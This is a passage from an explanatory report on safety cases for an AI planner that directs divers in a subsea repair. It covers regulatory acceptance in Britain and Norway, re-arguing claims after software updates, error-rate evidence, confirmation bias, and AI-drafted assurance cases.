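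Writing down the operating domain in detail led the team to consider failures outside the autonomous system that had not come up in earlier discussions. An operator could write the same kind of description even for a conventional repair.

### Who accepts the case

In British waters, the safety case for this repair may well not need any regulator's formal acceptance. A production platform needs a safety case accepted by the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, a partnership between HSE and OPRED (the offshore environmental regulator). But the operator of a high-hazard pipeline writes a separate document on preventing major accidents, which HSE can inspect but does not formally accept. The diving contractor must also write a plan for the diving project, which does not need advance approval either.

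If the valve is close to a platform, the platform's safety case may have to cover the work. A material change to that case needs the regulator's acceptance before it takes effect. In Norway, the operator needs Havtil's consent before it sends divers down, whoever plans the steps.

British nuclear sites have more formal internal checks. The site's licence holder owns the safety case and grades each change by how serious the consequences could be if the case is wrong. Independent assessors and the company's nuclear safety committee examine the most significant changes, and ONR can require its agreement before work starts. Mulvana and colleagues want these committees to include people who understand AI. They also point out that existing guidance deals with whole sites and facilities, so it is awkward to apply to one small robotic system. Their own approach, they add, does not fit some of the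 licence conditions.

An offshore operator could voluntarily copy the nuclear arrangement by appointing an assessor from another company, giving that person the power to stop the job, and paying the same fee whatever the verdict. Without such an assessor, outsiders might not read the safety case closely until after an accident.

### What to argue again after an update

A safety case describes one version of a system, but the software may change several times a year. *Management of Change in an Ever-Changing World* (Owen, 2025) reports on a workshop about this problem with more than 20 safety engineers from sectors including nuclear, oil and gas, and maritime. They described safety cases as static documents that companies finish at each major stage of a project. Owen recommends tying every version of the case to a version of the system and, ideally, linking individual requirements to the claims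 that depend on them. The team can then see which parts of the argument a change affects.

For the example job, the links might look like this:

| Change | Claims to argue again |
|---|---|
| New version of the planner | 3, 7 and 9 |
| New rule in the checker | 4, 5 and 9, including whether the rule conflicts with an old one |
| New camera or lamp | 2, 7 and 9 |
| Same equipment at another field | 2, 3, 8 and 10 |
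| New diving contractor | 4 and 11 |

Every change also means reviewing claim 1, because a new version or a new site may make a safer method practicable. Adelard wants companies to control the versions of the training data, the learning algorithm and the training process as well as the finished model. A company that buys its planner from a supplier may not have access to any of these. It should ask for at least notice of every change and the right to keep the old version until it has finished its checks.

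The planner's error rate is the hardest figure to renew. At 20 jobs a year, it would take about 15 years to complete the 299 clean jobs needed to support a figure of 1 in 100. If the supplier updates the planner every six months, each version does only 10 jobs. Ten clean jobs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 26%. Rehearsals can add evidence, but only if the planner behaves the same way in them as on real jobs.

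A cautious operator could therefore calculate the risk as if the new planner were wrong on every job:

1 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00005

That is 1 injury in 20,000 jobs, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury over a year of 20 jobs. This risk is too high to accept for long, but it shows how much protection the interlock and the supervisor can provide on their own, provided their rules and knowledge cover the planner's mistakes. Until the new version has a track record, the operator could require a person to write the plan and limit the planner to commenting on it.

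Adelard advises companies to consider, while still developing an AI system, whether they can afford to keep its justification up to date. Sometimes this may be feasible only if the system and its surroundings hardly change. A repair company that moves between fields every month would struggle to meet that condition.

### Confirmation bias

Leveson, who developed STPA, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in 2011. She warned that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. For example, many of the people involved in the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, which had flown for over 30 years, assumed from the start that it was safe. Leveson thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

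Defenders of safety cases mostly accept the danger and propose changes to the method. The *SSS'25 Event Report* (Hampton, 2025) summarises a talk in which Richard Hawkins, lead author of SACE, said that practice is often still poor. He wanted safety cases to consider how a system might be unsafe, and said engineers need to use existing tools better rather than invent more. One of these tools records challenges to an argument beside the argument. The "What would defeat it" column in the table does this in a simple form.

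Recording objections only partly helps, because people who want a safety case to succeed may record only the objections they can easily answer. An operator can test its reviewers by planting faults in a draft, such as a missing scenario or a test result from the wrong software version. Suppose the reviewers find 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the draft had about 15 real faults, and about three remain. Real faults are probably harder to find, so three is likely an underestimate.

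Abandoning safety cases would not remove the bias, because an inspector with a checklist can also see what they expect to see. No checklist yet exists for a planner that directs divers. With a written safety case, a sceptic at least has specific claims to challenge.

AI tools could soon make safety cases much easier to produce. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, expects engineers to have to justify using AI for now, and perhaps not using it later. He distinguishes between people who produce a good case because they struggled with it and people who produce one despite the struggle. If engineers notice a vented pipe because they struggled with the case, a language model that drafts it in an afternoon could leave them with a better document but less understanding of the job. The model could still be useful for finding broken links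 and out-of-date test results. But if the company uses the same model in its planner, the draft may omit the same hazards that the planner misses, so people should do the hazard study before they see the draft.
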